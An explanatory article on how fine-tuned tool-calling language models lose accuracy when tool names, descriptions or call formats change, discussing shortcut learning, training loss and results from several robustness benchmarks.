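# How fine-tuned tool callers fail when tool names, documentation or prompt formats change

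## What a tool caller reads and what can change

A tool caller is a language model that uses tool calling, also known as function calling, to request actions from other software. A developer gives the model a list of functions, such as a weather lookup and a currency converter. When a user's request needs one of them, the model writes a structured call containing the function's name and the values to pass to it. A program runs the function and returns the result to the model.

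Developers often fine-tune a model to call tools, which means training an existing model further on a smaller collection of recorded examples of tool use. Many of these models use the tools from their training accurately, but some lose much of that accuracy when a developer renames a function, rewrites its description or changes the prompt format, even though the function still does the same thing. It is unclear how much of this brittleness fine-tuning causes and how much any language model would show. The answer could help determine whether these models have learned what their tools do or only what the tools looked like in training.

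### From request to answer

The usual example of a tool is a weather lookup. The definition below is slightly reworded from the one in OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*.

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get the current weather for a city.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "City and country, for example Lisbon, Portugal"
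      },
      "units": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"],
        "description": "Temperature scale for the reply"
      }
    },
    "required": ["location", "units"]
  }
}
```

The part under "parameters" is the schema, the machine-readable definition of the tool's arguments. It gives their names and types, marks which ones the call must include, and here limits "units" to two values. The model never sees the function's code, so it has to decide from the function's name, the argument names and types, and the written documentation. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, the manual for a widely used library that turns Python functions into such definitions, warns that the converter ignores the function's body.

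Suppose a user asks what the weather is like in Paris. Before the model can respond, software merges the question and the tool definition into one string of text with a fixed layout, the chat template. Qwen's *Key Concepts* prints the template for Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. The text opens with a marker for a system message. A heading, "Tools", follows, with a sentence telling the model that it may call one or more functions. Then come the definitions, one JSON object per line between a pair of tags (JSON is a common text format for structured data), and an instruction to write each call as a JSON object between another pair of tags. The user's question comes after all this, and a last marker opens the model's own reply. The model continues the text, and if all goes well the continuation contains this line inside the required tags:

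```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "units": "celsius"}}
```

A program finds the tags, reads the JSON, runs the function and gets back something like `{"temperature": 25, "unit": "C"}`. It appends that result to the conversation and runs the model again. This time the model answers in an ordinary sentence that it is 25 degrees in Paris.

The interface is everything in that text that concerns the tools: their names, descriptions and schemas, the list of available tools, and the call format. Its layout also affects how the model calls tools. OpenAI notes that its software puts function definitions in the system message in a syntax the model was trained on. Qwen's *Function Calling* recommends a particular template style for best results and warns that a model may not follow the protocol even with the right template.

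### Two ways to train a tool caller

The older method is imitation, and *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe. A strong model, the teacher, works through tasks in some environment while the developers record every call and result. They may discard the failed attempts. They then train a weaker model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's actions by making each next piece of the recorded text more probable given what came before. This is trajectory fine-tuning ("SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning). If every recording uses `get_weather`, the student is trained to write exactly that string, with the same documentation in view each time. When the developers later test the student in the environment that supplied the recordings, the interface is the same as in training.

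In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of learning from a teacher's transcript. A program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used ToolRL, a published recipe of this kind that rewards the model for the right tool name and parameters, to train a general-purpose Qwen model with three billion parameters on about 4,000 examples. The model has some freedom in how it reaches the right call, but a habit of picking the familiar name also earns full reward as long as the names stay the same.

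Such a habit is an interface shortcut, which works on the training interface even if the model doesn't read the documentation. Gu and colleagues contrast it with semantic learning, in which the model chooses a tool based on what the documentation and results show the tool does. The two can produce identical scores on the training interface.

A narrowly trained model gets its tool skill mainly from fine-tuning on a single collection of tools, traces or formats. A general model has had broad training in following instructions and no fine-tuning on the tools or traces under test. The difference is one of degree, since general models also train on tool calls in some preferred syntax, as OpenAI's remark shows. Comparing a narrow model with an unrelated general one proves little, because the two also differ in size, age and many other ways. It is fairer to compare a fine-tuned model with the model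 it started from, and the 21 models that Zhou and colleagues tested include several such pairs.

### Changing the weather tool

Developers have many ways to alter an interface while leaving the function alone. The table applies the main ones to `get_weather`.

| Change | What happens to the weather tool | Is it still the same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym name | `get_weather` becomes `lookup_weather` | Yes |
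| Meaningless name | `get_weather` becomes `function_01` | Yes, while an accurate description remains |
| Renamed argument | `location` becomes `place` | Yes, if the schema shows the new name |
| Reworded description | The text becomes "Reports present conditions in a given town" | Yes |
| Stale description | The schema requires `place`, but an example in the description still uses `location` | Yes, though the documentation contradicts itself |
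| Distractor tool | `get_air_quality` joins the list | Yes, for requests that `get_weather` clearly serves better |
| New call format | The model must write `get_weather(location="Paris, France", units="celsius")` instead of JSON | Yes |

A semantics-preserving perturbation is a change that leaves the right tool available and its behaviour as it was. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) formalises this by writing a tool's interface as a triple (d, s, C), where d is the description, s the schema and C the set of candidate tools that the model can see. Any of the three may change, provided the underlying tool stays the same. Software companies routinely make such edits. The Model Context Protocol, a standard through which servers offer tools to models, specifies a notification for when a server's list of tools changes.

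A model can still guess what a tool renamed `lookup_weather` does from the name alone, but if the tool is renamed `function_01`, the model has to use the description. Gu and colleagues test both kinds of name and keep the functional descriptions in each case. If an experimenter used `function_01` and also deleted the description, failure would not be evidence of memorization, because the model would have no way to tell what the tool does. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) uses a graded scale of names, from a readable alias through a half-opaque identifier to something resembling an internal code.

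An added tool counts as a distractor only if it resembles the correct tool and serves the request less well. In the set of tools that Zheng and colleagues built, the neighbours of `get_weather` are `get_temperature` and `get_air_quality`. `get_weather` is the better choice for a user who wants to know the weather in Paris, but `get_temperature` would do as well or better for one who asks how warm it is there. A scorer that accepted only `get_weather` for the second request would penalize a sensible decision.

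Some changes clearly alter the task. *AgentPerturb* (2026) includes one that hides a required argument. If `location` disappears from the schema but the function still needs it, a model can't learn this from the documentation. A model that had memorized the old schema might supply `location` anyway and succeed, so the test could reward the memorization that researchers want to detect. A false description of the correct tool creates the same problem, because a model that relies on the documentation will go wrong.

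Call formats vary between test collections, between models, and between generations of the same model family. The test collections that Zhou and colleagues combined use three formats: function-style calls in square brackets, JSON between tags, and ReAct, in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions. Within JSON, Qwen's template puts the function's name before the arguments, while the model in Hugging Face's example writes the arguments first. Qwen's documentation for Qwen2 offers ReAct as a way to call functions, but the Qwen3 guide advises against templates of that type because the model may write one of the template's stop words in the middle of its reasoning.

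### Scoring a call

The easiest way to check a call is to compare it with a reference answer, the gold call. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, a representation of its structure, and checks that, because comparing raw strings would count a stray space or a different order of arguments as an error. This check doesn't need working functions, so it scales to thousands of them.

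Even with structural matching, whoever writes the scorer must decide which differences count as errors. NVIDIA's *Function Calling Evaluation* gives an example with a `get_weather` function whose units default to Celsius, and the expected calls contain only the city. A model that spelled out "celsius" would be requesting the same thing. Free-text arguments are harder to score. Chattopadhyay and colleagues inspected 13 calls that their scorer had marked wrong even after an attempt at repair, and judged 11 of them correct in substance. One had "the office" where the gold call had "Office". Strict scoring can also create false gains. A Mistral model scored 0.740 on the original interface and 0.777 on the changed one, but 15 of its 23 apparent improvements came from formatting accidents in the original calls. A difference of three or four points under a strict scorer may therefore reflect formatting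 rather than better or worse tool calling.

When an experimenter renames part of a schema, the gold call has to change too. If `location` became `place` but the gold call still contained `location`, models that followed the new schema would be marked wrong, and those that kept using the old name would be marked right. Chattopadhyay and colleagues rewrite the gold call in the new schema before scoring.

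A second method runs the call and compares the output. It can accept arguments that are worded differently but equally correct, because "Paris" and "Paris, France" may well return the same weather. Zheng and colleagues combine the two checks. Their 40 tools run locally and always give the same output for the same valid arguments, and a call succeeds only if the tool, the schema, the arguments, the executed output and the final result are all correct.

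The third measure is task success, which suits work that takes many steps. In the environments that Gu and colleagues use, the model acts until it finishes the task or reaches a limit on the number of rounds, and in most of them the score is whether it succeeded. Under this measure, the effect of a rename depends on whether the model recovers from it. A model that tries the old name, sees an error and switches to the new one loses a single step, but one that keeps repeating the old name fails the task even if its plan was sound.

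### The size of a loss

The robustness gap is accuracy on the original interface minus accuracy on the changed one, in percentage points. Retention is the share of the original accuracy that survives. With A₀ for the original accuracy and A₁ for the accuracy after the change:

robustness gap = A₀ − A₁

retention = A₁ / A₀ = 1 − (robustness gap / A₀)

The gap and retention can rank models in opposite orders. In a hypothetical test of 100 weather requests, a strong tool caller answers 90 correctly with `get_weather` and 60 with `function_01`, a gap of 30 points and a retention of 67%. A weak one drops from 20 to 5, a smaller gap of 15 points but a retention of only 25%. The weak model's gap could not have exceeded 20 points, because accuracy cannot fall below zero. This floor effect means that a model with low accuracy on the original names can only show a small gap, whatever it has learned.

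Points lost and the share of accuracy retained can rank models differently, as they do in Gu and colleagues' results for AgentLM, a family of models with trajectory fine-tuning. They tested three sizes on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the model acts through text commands. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, scored 5 on the original interface and 0 with either synonyms or meaningless names. The 14-billion model scored 40 on the original interface, 30 with synonyms and 0 with meaningless names. Averaged over the two renamings, the 7-billion model lost only 5 points and the 14-billion model lost 25, but the 7-billion model retained none of its accuracy while the 14-billion model retained 37.5%. (Gu and colleagues report these losses as negative numbers.) Retention is less reliable when the original score is very low, because it can depend on very few tasks. Every ALFWorld score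 in that comparison is a multiple of five, which would fit a test of 20 tasks, so the 7-billion model's score of 5 may be one solved task. The 37.5% also combines two very different results, since the 14-billion model kept three quarters of its accuracy with synonyms and none with meaningless names.

The reversal appears among stronger models too. Zhou and colleagues ran tests with misleading descriptions and misleading labels about a tool's cost or speed. LoopTool-32B, which was trained on tool use with reinforcement learning, began at 77.9% and lost 50.9 points, keeping about 35% of its accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small general model, began at 51.8% and lost 37.2 points, keeping about 28%. The general model looks more robust when measured by points lost, but the fine-tuned model does when measured by the share of accuracy kept. I would not rely on either ranking, because each loss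 has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and the original score includes requests from a collection that was not used in the misleading-label tests.

*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern in general question answering. Granite-Instruct, a 13-billion-parameter model, ranked among the most robust models even though its average accuracy was lower than that of others. Reading a gap beside the starting accuracy guards against mistaking a small gap for high accuracy.

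Both measures also offset losses with gains. If a rename breaks ten calls and happens to fix four others, the gap is six calls. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore also look at the originally-correct slice, the requests that the model handled correctly before the change, and count how many it now gets wrong. This count includes only the losses, so it tends to look worse than the gap.

Gaps from different studies rarely measure the same thing. Zheng and colleagues average over light, medium and heavy versions of each change, while Gu and colleagues average over two kinds of renaming. *perturber* (2026), which offers a standard catalogue of 68 text changes, argues more generally that each research group builds its own perturbations, and that small differences between them make results hard to compare. Comparing two models within one study, under the same changes and scorer, is much safer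 than comparing gaps from different papers.

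## Why training on one set of names rewards memorizing them

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a thousand recorded weather requests, all of which offer `get_weather` under that name and with the same description. The model can learn to produce the recorded calls either by reading the description (semantic learning) or by memorizing which name goes with weather requests (an interface shortcut). Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) point out in *One Task, Many Interfaces* that, because both lead to the same calls, the training objective doesn't favour reading the description.

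Testing on new requests doesn't reveal this memorization. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the model has memorized a link between a kind of request and a name, and that link works just as well for a question about Oslo that it has never seen. A developer who sets aside a tenth of the recordings as a test will get a high score from either policy.

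### The loss on a tool's name

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. For one recorded call it is

L = − Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, including the request and the tool definitions, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the recorded call. The loss is low when the model gives each recorded token a high probability. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

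Suppose the model's vocabulary splits `get_weather` into two tokens, `get` and `_weather`, and after some training the model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98. The loss on the name is −ln 0.99 − ln 0.98, or about 0.03 nats. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so it is the same whether the model got them from the tool's description or from the word "weather" in the request. Further training can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero in either case.

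Training also gives a model very little push towards using the description once it predicts the name well from the request. Each update moves the raw score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.75 at p = 0.25 but only 0.02 at p = 0.98.

Now suppose that the developer lists four tools in each example, gives them new random names every time, shuffles the list and rewrites the recorded call to match. The argument names are random too, since a tool with an argument called `location` would give itself away. Only the descriptions show which tool is which. A model that ignores them can see four strings, and each is equally likely to be the right one. If it gives them probabilities q₁ to q₄, its expected loss on the choice is

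−¼ (ln q₁ + ln q₂ + ln q₃ + ln q₄)

The probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the expected loss is lowest when each is ¼, at ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. Putting 0.7 on one string and 0.1 on each of the others raises it to 1.82. A model that reads the descriptions can still get close to zero. With random names, reading the descriptions can therefore lower the loss by up to 1.39 nats per choice, while with fixed names it can make almost no difference.

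A model that ignored the whole tool list would have a loss far above ln 4, because it would have to guess the string. There are about 916 million five-character strings of letters and digits, so guessing at random would give a loss of about 20.6 nats.

The 1.39 nats can be hard to notice in the average loss. If a call has 20 tokens and the model is nearly certain of the rest, the average is only 0.07 nats per token. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *TL-Training* that standard fine-tuning treats all tokens as equally important, although a few of them determine which tool the model calls. They examined the wrong tool choices of two fine-tuned tool callers and found that the first token of the name was already wrong in 53% of ToolLLaMA-2-7B's errors and 65% of NexusRaven-13B's. In the other errors, the wrong name began the same way as the right one. When they corrected the first wrong token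 by hand, the model produced the right name.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Ye and colleagues base the reward only on the call, giving 1 for a correct call, −1.5 for the wrong tool and −2 for a tool that doesn't exist. The ToolRL recipe uses GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same request and reinforces those that score above their average. If a familiar name makes every attempt correct, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing more from the reward.

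### Stars, moons and tool names

Researchers knew this problem from image recognition well before anyone fine-tuned tool callers. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Because the network had learned to classify the pictures by the location of the shapes, it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

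The network could classify the training pictures using at least three features: the shape's outline, its position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the pictures favours the outline, although people expect the network to use it. In a tool caller, the description corresponds to the outline and the familiar name corresponds to the position.

Geirhos and colleagues give two reasons why a network would settle on the shortcut when both rules fit. The usual classification loss, which is also the loss above, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual training algorithms favor simple functions. They compare this with blocking in animal learning, where an animal that already associates a flash of light with food may fail to learn a second signal that predicts the food equally well. Larger datasets rarely remove the opportunity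 for a shortcut. Ten thousand more recordings that all use `get_weather` would leave both policies with the same loss.

Whether memorizing names is simpler than reading descriptions should depend on the collection of tools. An agent trained on a shopping site where it can only search and click has two names to memorize. With thousands of tools, each in a handful of recordings, a model would have to learn thousands of associations, while reading descriptions is one skill that covers them all. If the same request also appears with different lists of tools, a memorized name will sometimes be missing from the list, and the loss will rise. So the argument that training rewards memorizing names applies best to narrow collections with a fixed list.

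### Three ways for a name to mislead

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Function-Calling for On-Device Language Models via Function Masking*, apply this kind of reasoning to function and argument names. They built Hammer, a family of small tool callers for phones, after noticing that existing tool callers did well on some benchmarks and badly on others. They attribute much of this inconsistency to names and describe three kinds of error, each with a hypothetical example.

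A function name can mislead a model if it had a different meaning in training. If `fetch_data` retrieved user records from a database during training, a model may choose it for such a request even where `fetch_data` now gets data from an external service. Argument names can mislead in the same way. A model that has learned to fill `timeout` with a whole number of seconds may write `10` for a function that expects the text "10s". Even when the names are unfamiliar, a model trained on one naming style, such as `snake_case`, may become less confident when a developer uses another, such as `CamelCase`.

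The `fetch_data` and `timeout` errors follow directly from the argument about loss, because the old meaning was always right in training. The effect of naming style is less closely tied to that argument, because a model could read every description properly and still do worse on text that looks unlike its training data.

As evidence, Lin and colleagues compare three fine-tuned tool callers on five benchmarks. The score for BFCL is overall accuracy. The score for the other four is F1, which measures exact matches in names and arguments.

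| Model | BFCL | API-Bank | Seal-Tools | Tool-Alpaca | Nexus Raven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-7B-fc | 79.4 | 72.5 | 76.9 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Granite-20B-FunctionCalling | 76.6 | 68.5 | 92.7 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| Gorilla-OpenFunctions-v2-7B | 79.1 | 62.5 | 91.1 | 51.3 | 68.4 |

xLAM-7B-fc leads on three benchmarks and comes last on Seal-Tools and Nexus Raven, by at least 14 and 10 points. That reversal needs explaining. The spread of its scores doesn't, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and general models vary too. In the same paper, GPT-4 ranges from 57.0 on the harder part of API-Bank to 94.0 on Seal-Tools, a wider range than xLAM's on those F1 benchmarks.

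Lin and colleagues' error counts suggest that trouble with long, complicated functions is a more likely explanation for most of the Nexus Raven result than unfamiliar names. xLAM got 220 of the 318 requests wrong, but it picked the wrong function in only 13 and filled in the arguments wrongly in 21. In the other 186, it called nothing because it wrongly treated every tool as irrelevant. It did this for 83% of the requests whose function had five or more arguments, and for 39% of the rest. Unfamiliar names may also have contributed, since xLAM's wrongful refusals on 294 Seal-Tools requests rose from 37 to 70 when Lin and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings.

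How often a model refuses also depends heavily on whether its training includes requests that no tool can serve, a factor unrelated to names. When Lin and colleagues left such examples out of Hammer's training, the 7-billion-parameter model recognized only 16 of 1,115 requests as having no suitable tool. With the examples included, it recognized 745.

The starting model also matters. xLAM began as a DeepSeek coding model. When Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on the same public data, with the original names, it scored 91.0 on Seal-Tools and 72.7 on Nexus Raven, about 14 and 15 points above xLAM. If fixed names in the training data were the main cause, Qwen2 should have had the same problem. Training the DeepSeek model with Hammer's method, which hides some of the names, helped even more, but that method also adds the requests that no tool can serve, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect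 of names.

### From a possible shortcut to a learned one

Using a tool's name is often sensible because developers choose names to say what functions do. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) compares two ways of helping small models choose tools without training. PA-Tool renames the tools to match what the model expects, and EasyTool rewrites their descriptions. On a test with similar tools, Llama 3.2 3B chose correctly 65.7% of the time with PA-Tool's names and 45.3% with EasyTool's descriptions. Some other models benefited more from the descriptions.

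Some developers build the memorizing policy on purpose. *ToolWeaver* (2026) describes a widely used method that adds one new token to the model's vocabulary for each tool and trains the model to produce the right token directly from the request, without a separate search for suitable tools. This works as long as the set of tools doesn't change, but Ye and colleagues note that models trained this way have a limited ability to adapt to new tools.

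The argument about loss shows that a model can memorize names without raising its training loss, but not that a particular model did so, and a model may well use both names and descriptions. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied a case of this in Laya, a small model that scores a list of options, each with a name and a one-sentence description. Laya doesn't write calls, but its choice has much the same form as a tool caller's. After fine-tuning with fixed names, it answered 86.4% of 951 questions correctly. Replacing the names with letters lowered accuracy by about one point, and deleting the descriptions lowered it by 2.6 points. When Khan and colleagues moved each name to another option's description, the model followed the name on 58.8% of the questions and the description on 33.1%. Because Laya could manage with either cue, it looks almost perfectly robust on a renaming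 test, even though it usually followed the name when the two disagreed.

They also repeated the fine-tuning on the same data with three other random seeds, which change only chance details of the training. All four versions scored between 85.8% and 86.6% with the original names, but they relied on those names to very different degrees. When the researchers swapped two of the names, the share of answers that followed the name ranged from 36.7% to 63.9%.

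It isn't clear that fine-tuning created the habit, either. Laya followed the moved names on 52.7% of the questions before fine-tuning, and its four fine-tuned versions did so on 47.8% to 58.8%. The version trained with added neutral-name examples still followed the moved names 51.6% of the time. The loss calculation suggests that the habit remained because neutral names reward reading only in the examples that contain them, and the familiar name is still right in all the others.

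To find out what a tool caller learned, an experimenter has to create a situation in which the two policies write different calls. The table shows four such situations for the weather tool.

| Change | A model that relies on descriptions | A model that relies on the old name |
|---|---|---|
| `get_weather` becomes `function_01`, with the same description | Calls `function_01` | Writes `get_weather` or guesses |
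| After a call to `get_weather`, an error message lists the valid names | Switches to a valid name | Writes `get_weather` again |
| The same function appears as both `get_weather` and `lookup_weather` | Uses both about equally | Nearly always uses `get_weather` |
| `get_weather` and `convert_currency` exchange names | Calls the tool described as a weather lookup | Calls the currency converter |

These observations are not equally strong evidence of memorization. A drop after a meaningless rename could come from a model that reads descriptions but has lost a useful second clue, so it helps to know how the model did on the same change before fine-tuning. A model that reads the listed names but skips the descriptions would also fail on `function_01`, without having memorized anything. Preferring the familiar name when both are offered is harmless, and a model that understands the tool perfectly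 might do it. Swapping the names shows which cue the model relies on more, though a model that relies more on the name may still be able to use the description, as Laya could.

Of these failures, repeating an old name after an error is the hardest to explain if the model is reading the names it is given. For example, Gu and colleagues renamed the action `click` to `press` on a simulated shopping site. The fine-tuned model kept writing `click` even though the site's messages listed `find` and `press` as the only valid actions.

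## Benchmarks that corrupt names and add similar tools

A direct way to look for interface shortcuts is to give a model ordinary requests with corrupted tool names and count how many calls are still correct. Researchers have built several benchmarks this way since 2024. Most test finished models but not their versions from before fine-tuning, so they measure how much accuracy drops when the interface changes but give little evidence about why.

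### Five levels of damage

*RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first of these benchmarks. It uses 105 requests from seven areas, including personal life and financial transactions, with a pool of 568 tools and correct calls labelled by hand. It also has four damaged versions of the interface. These keep the original tool descriptions, so a model that relied on them could still find the right tool. The table shows the weather tool in each version.

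| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | `get_weather` with the argument `location` |
| Slight | Names gain, lose or change up to a third of their characters | `get_weather` becomes `gt_wether` |
| Medium | Names run backwards or become random strings | `get_weather` becomes `rehtaew_teg` |
| Heavy | All the tool names change places, or some tools gain a required argument with a random name and argument names may change places | The weather lookup carries the name `convert_currency` |
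| Union | One kind of damage to tool names and one to arguments | `rehtaew_teg`, with `location` misspelled as `locaton` |

At the slight, medium and heavy levels, half of the cases corrupt tool names and half corrupt arguments. The heavy level is harsher because a shuffled name points to the wrong tool rather than just being uninformative. The heavy level also adds an argument that a correct call must include, so this change does not preserve semantics, although a description tells the model which short string to write.

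Ye and colleagues check each call in three stages, first for the right tool, then for the right set of argument names, and then for the right values. A call that fails one stage fails the later ones too. Four of the six models they tested were trained specifically to use tools. The two versions of ToolLLaMA-2-7B started from Llama 2 and were each trained on more than 120,000 examples, and the two versions of NexusRaven-13B started from the programming model Code Llama. The other two models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, were general models. Three university students also did the same tasks with the same documentation. Each cell below gives the percentage that passed each stage, in order.

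| | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v1 | 67 / 46 / 29 | 58 / 41 / 24 | 57 / 38 / 22 | 43 / 28 / 14 | 45 / 35 / 16 |
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v2 | 70 / 44 / 26 | 66 / 40 / 24 | 60 / 36 / 21 | 47 / 27 / 15 | 44 / 28 / 16 |
| NexusRaven-13B-v1 | 55 / 15 / 2 | 53 / 17 / 3 | 53 / 15 / 2 | 44 / 10 / 1 | 43 / 11 / 2 |
| NexusRaven-13B-v2 | 73 / 56 / 37 | 76 / 57 / 39 | 72 / 50 / 34 | 62 / 38 / 30 | 56 / 37 / 23 |
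| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75 / 48 / 30 | 59 / 28 / 20 | 70 / 44 / 30 | 56 / 24 / 16 | 53 / 28 / 18 |
| GPT-4 | 80 / 52 / 40 | 77 / 44 / 36 | 84 / 54 / 46 | 60 / 33 / 25 | 58 / 39 / 30 |
| Students | 89 / 89 / 74 | 89 / 86 / 74 | 89 / 83 / 71 | 86 / 80 / 69 | 86 / 83 / 71 |

Between the clean and union levels, the models' scores for choosing the tool fell by 12 to 27 points, while the students' fell by 3. The students' scores show that the documentation still contained enough information to choose the tool.

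The medium level comes closest to replacing a name with `function_01`. At this level, ToolLLaMA's two versions lost 10 and 11 points of accuracy in choosing the tool, NexusRaven-13B-v2 lost 1, and GPT-4 gained 4, which could easily be chance with so few requests. These averages understate the effect of renaming because the right tool has a new name in only about a quarter of cases. Half of the medium cases corrupt tool names, and those change the names of only half the tools on the list. If ToolLLaMA's whole loss came from the cases where the right tool was renamed, its accuracy on them fell by about 40 points.

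NexusRaven-13B-v1 illustrates the floor effect. Its complete-call scores did not differ significantly across the five levels, but it completed only about 2% of calls correctly with the clean names.

Ye and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the first two rounds of each task and scored the third. These examples of the tools in use raised its accuracy by about 23 points on average but did not make it less sensitive to the names, as the standard deviation across the five levels grew from 8 to 13 points.

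### Correcting the spelling of a name

The GPT models did worse with slightly misspelled tool names than with random or reversed ones because they corrected the spelling. When a request needed a tool called `predOict_aTge`, described as predicting people's ages from their names, GPT-3.5 called `predict_age`, which did not exist.

At the slight level, this kind of correction caused 34% of GPT-3.5's wrong tool choices (29 of its 210 calls) and 29% of GPT-4's (14 of 210). If the scorer had accepted these calls, GPT-3.5 would have chosen correctly 73% of the time instead of 59%, close to its 75% with clean names.

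In these cases the model chose the right tool but failed to copy its name. The scorer was right to reject the call, because it would fail in a real program that looks up functions by their exact names, but the error isn't evidence that the model misunderstood the tool. A model could also make this error without any fine-tuning on `predict_age`, since broad experience of English and code makes the normal spelling more probable.

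Across all the levels, GPT-3.5 called nonexistent tools 50 times and GPT-4 23 times. The two ToolLLaMA versions did this 53 and 65 times, and the two NexusRaven versions only 6 and 0 times. The models trained specifically for tool use therefore had both the highest and the lowest counts. Ye and colleagues suggest that NexusRaven benefited from starting with a model trained on code.

### The same test in 2026

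The models in the original RoTBench study are now old. Tajdini and colleagues reran it in 2026 on small Qwen models, as a side test for a new training method. Their results include the same models before and after training with ToolRL, the reinforcement learning recipe for tool calling. The table gives the percentage of complete calls that were correct. For the last row, they replaced the tool names with neutral identifiers before applying the same kinds of damage.

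| | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before ToolRL | 39.0 | 37.1 | 38.1 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after ToolRL | 40.0 | 41.0 | 41.0 | 22.9 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B before ToolRL | 53.3 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 32.9 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B after ToolRL | 42.9 | 33.8 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B before ToolRL, neutral names | 42.9 | 37.1 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 34.3 |

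The margins of error are roughly ±9 points for the clean and union levels and ±6 or 7 for the others. Within those margins, ToolRL did not make either model more brittle. The gap between clean and heavy accuracy was 17.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B before training and 17.1 after. For Qwen3.5-4B, the gap shrank from 20.4 points to 15.8, but the trained model was worse at every level, and its heavy accuracy was 63% of its clean accuracy, almost the same as the 62% before training. Since ToolRL did not train the models on RoTBench's tools, these results were unlikely to reveal a habit tied to particular tool names from training.

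Qwen3.5-4B already relied on meaningful tool names before this training. Replacing them with neutral names lowered its clean score from 53.3 to 42.9, but raised its score from 32.9 to 43.3 at the heavy level, where half of the cases have misleading, shuffled names. This reliance may have come partly from Qwen3.5's own general tool training, but narrow fine-tuning wasn't necessary to produce it.

### Adding similar tools

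Developers usually control tool names, so random strings and shuffled labels are unlikely to appear by accident. They have less control over how users word requests or which related tools a search component lists. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested changes to both on 200 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard.

To enlarge the lists, they had one model write requests related to the original and another write a tool for each new request in the style of the existing definitions. They removed new tools that were too similar to the correct one. The average list grew from 2.7 tools to 5.6. They also had a model paraphrase each request while keeping its numbers and names. A manual check of 50 paraphrases found no change in meaning.

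| Model | Original accuracy | Larger list | Points lost | Reworded request | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5 | 96.5 | 1.0 | 85.0 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5 | 95.0 | 1.5 | 83.5 | 13.0 |
| o1-mini | 90.5 | 88.5 | 2.0 | 77.0 | 13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 89.0 | 2.5 | 84.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 92.5 | 4.0 | 82.5 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5 | 90.5 | 4.0 | 78.5 | 16.0 |
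| GPT-4o mini | 92.5 | 87.0 | 5.5 | 76.5 | 16.0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5 | 87.0 | 7.5 | 77.0 | 17.5 |

(The table omits Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its printed accuracies duplicate GPT-4o mini's and don't match its own percentage drops.)

Adding similar tools lowered every model's accuracy, though a one-point loss is only two requests. The models sometimes chose the wrong function, made two calls instead of one or filled in the wrong values. In one case, a user asked for Manchester United's Premier League ranking, and a model called a function that returns the whole league table instead of one that returns a single team's position. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor count this as a failure because the other function was more appropriate. The model understood the request but chose a less precise tool, and the user would probably still get the right answer because the table includes the team's position.

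### Errors created by the scorer

Rewording the requests appears to hurt performance far more than adding tools does, but Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute most of that drop to the scoring. For example, one original request asks about the humidity in "Miami,Florida" over the next seven days, and the scorer accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location. The paraphrase says "Miami,FL", so models wrote "Miami, FL", which the scorer rejected because it was not on the list.

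Mismatched argument values made up 70% to 90% of the errors on reworded requests. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor do not count how many of those values were equivalent in meaning to the expected ones, so these percentages are only an upper limit on the share of errors that were harmless. Qwen2.5-72B got 5 of the 200 original requests wrong and 30 of the reworded ones, a drop of 12.5 points. If 70% to 90% of those 30 errors were value mismatches, 3 to 9 were of other kinds, and the model's real loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to most of the 12.5 points.

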